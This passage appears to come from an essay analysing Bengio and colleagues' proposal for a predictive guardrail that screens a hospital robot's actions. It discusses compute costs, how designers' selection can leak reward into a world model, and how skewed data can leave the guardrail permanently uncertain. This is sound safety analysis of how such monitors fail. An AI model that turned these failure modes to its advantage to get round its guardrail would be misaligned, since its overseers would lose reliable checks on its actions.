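The most obvious objection is that this approach would take too many resources. Exact inference over all theories is intractable, and as of 2025 researchers had tried the proposed approximations only on short theories in narrow domains. Bengio and colleagues argue that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, so a hospital with a very capable robot would need a second system at least as capable. The Predictor also can't start from an existing language model, because those models have already learned to imitate people. However, the world model could generate its own training examples, which should reduce the need for real data.

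Even here, practical concerns affect what the system learns, because its capacity is limited. Bengio and colleagues expect a system with finite computing power to rely on theories that take less computation to use, such as chemistry in place of quantum physics for large molecules. The shortcuts it keeps will depend on which domains training concentrates on. People have to choose those domains, so the proposal addresses Demski's second complaint by letting them decide what is worth predicting. If they choose badly, the Predictor may be vague about the harms that the guardrail needs to detect.

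Information about value can also leak into the model without appearing in any loss. Suppose the designers fit twenty corridor models by plain maximum likelihood, each to its own 100 trips, and keep the one whose robot scores highest under the old reward, which ignored injuries. A model that saw at most one meeting in its 100 trips will predict a rate of 1% or less, so its robot never slows down and scores higher. Each model has a 3.7% chance of seeing so few meetings, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does is 53%. The designers would then deploy a model with a reward-favourable error, even though they had not used reward to fit any of the models. Consequence-invariance forbids this kind of selection, but choosing between versions of an agent by their results is so common that a team might not notice it was breaking the rule.

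Reward's influence on beliefs is hardest to remove when it comes through the data. Bengio and colleagues assume that the dataset becomes increasingly informative about causes in the world, and they don't analyze deliberately skewed data. Delivery records may not meet that assumption, because a robot that avoids the ramp collects no data about it, however long it works. A guardrail could make this gap permanent. If the Predictor's estimate of the ramp's safety is uncertain, the guardrail keeps the robot off the ramp, and the next training run contains no new evidence about it. An experiment would settle the question, but the guardrail that screens experiments relies on the same uncertain estimate, so someone at the hospital may have to inspect the ramp in person.
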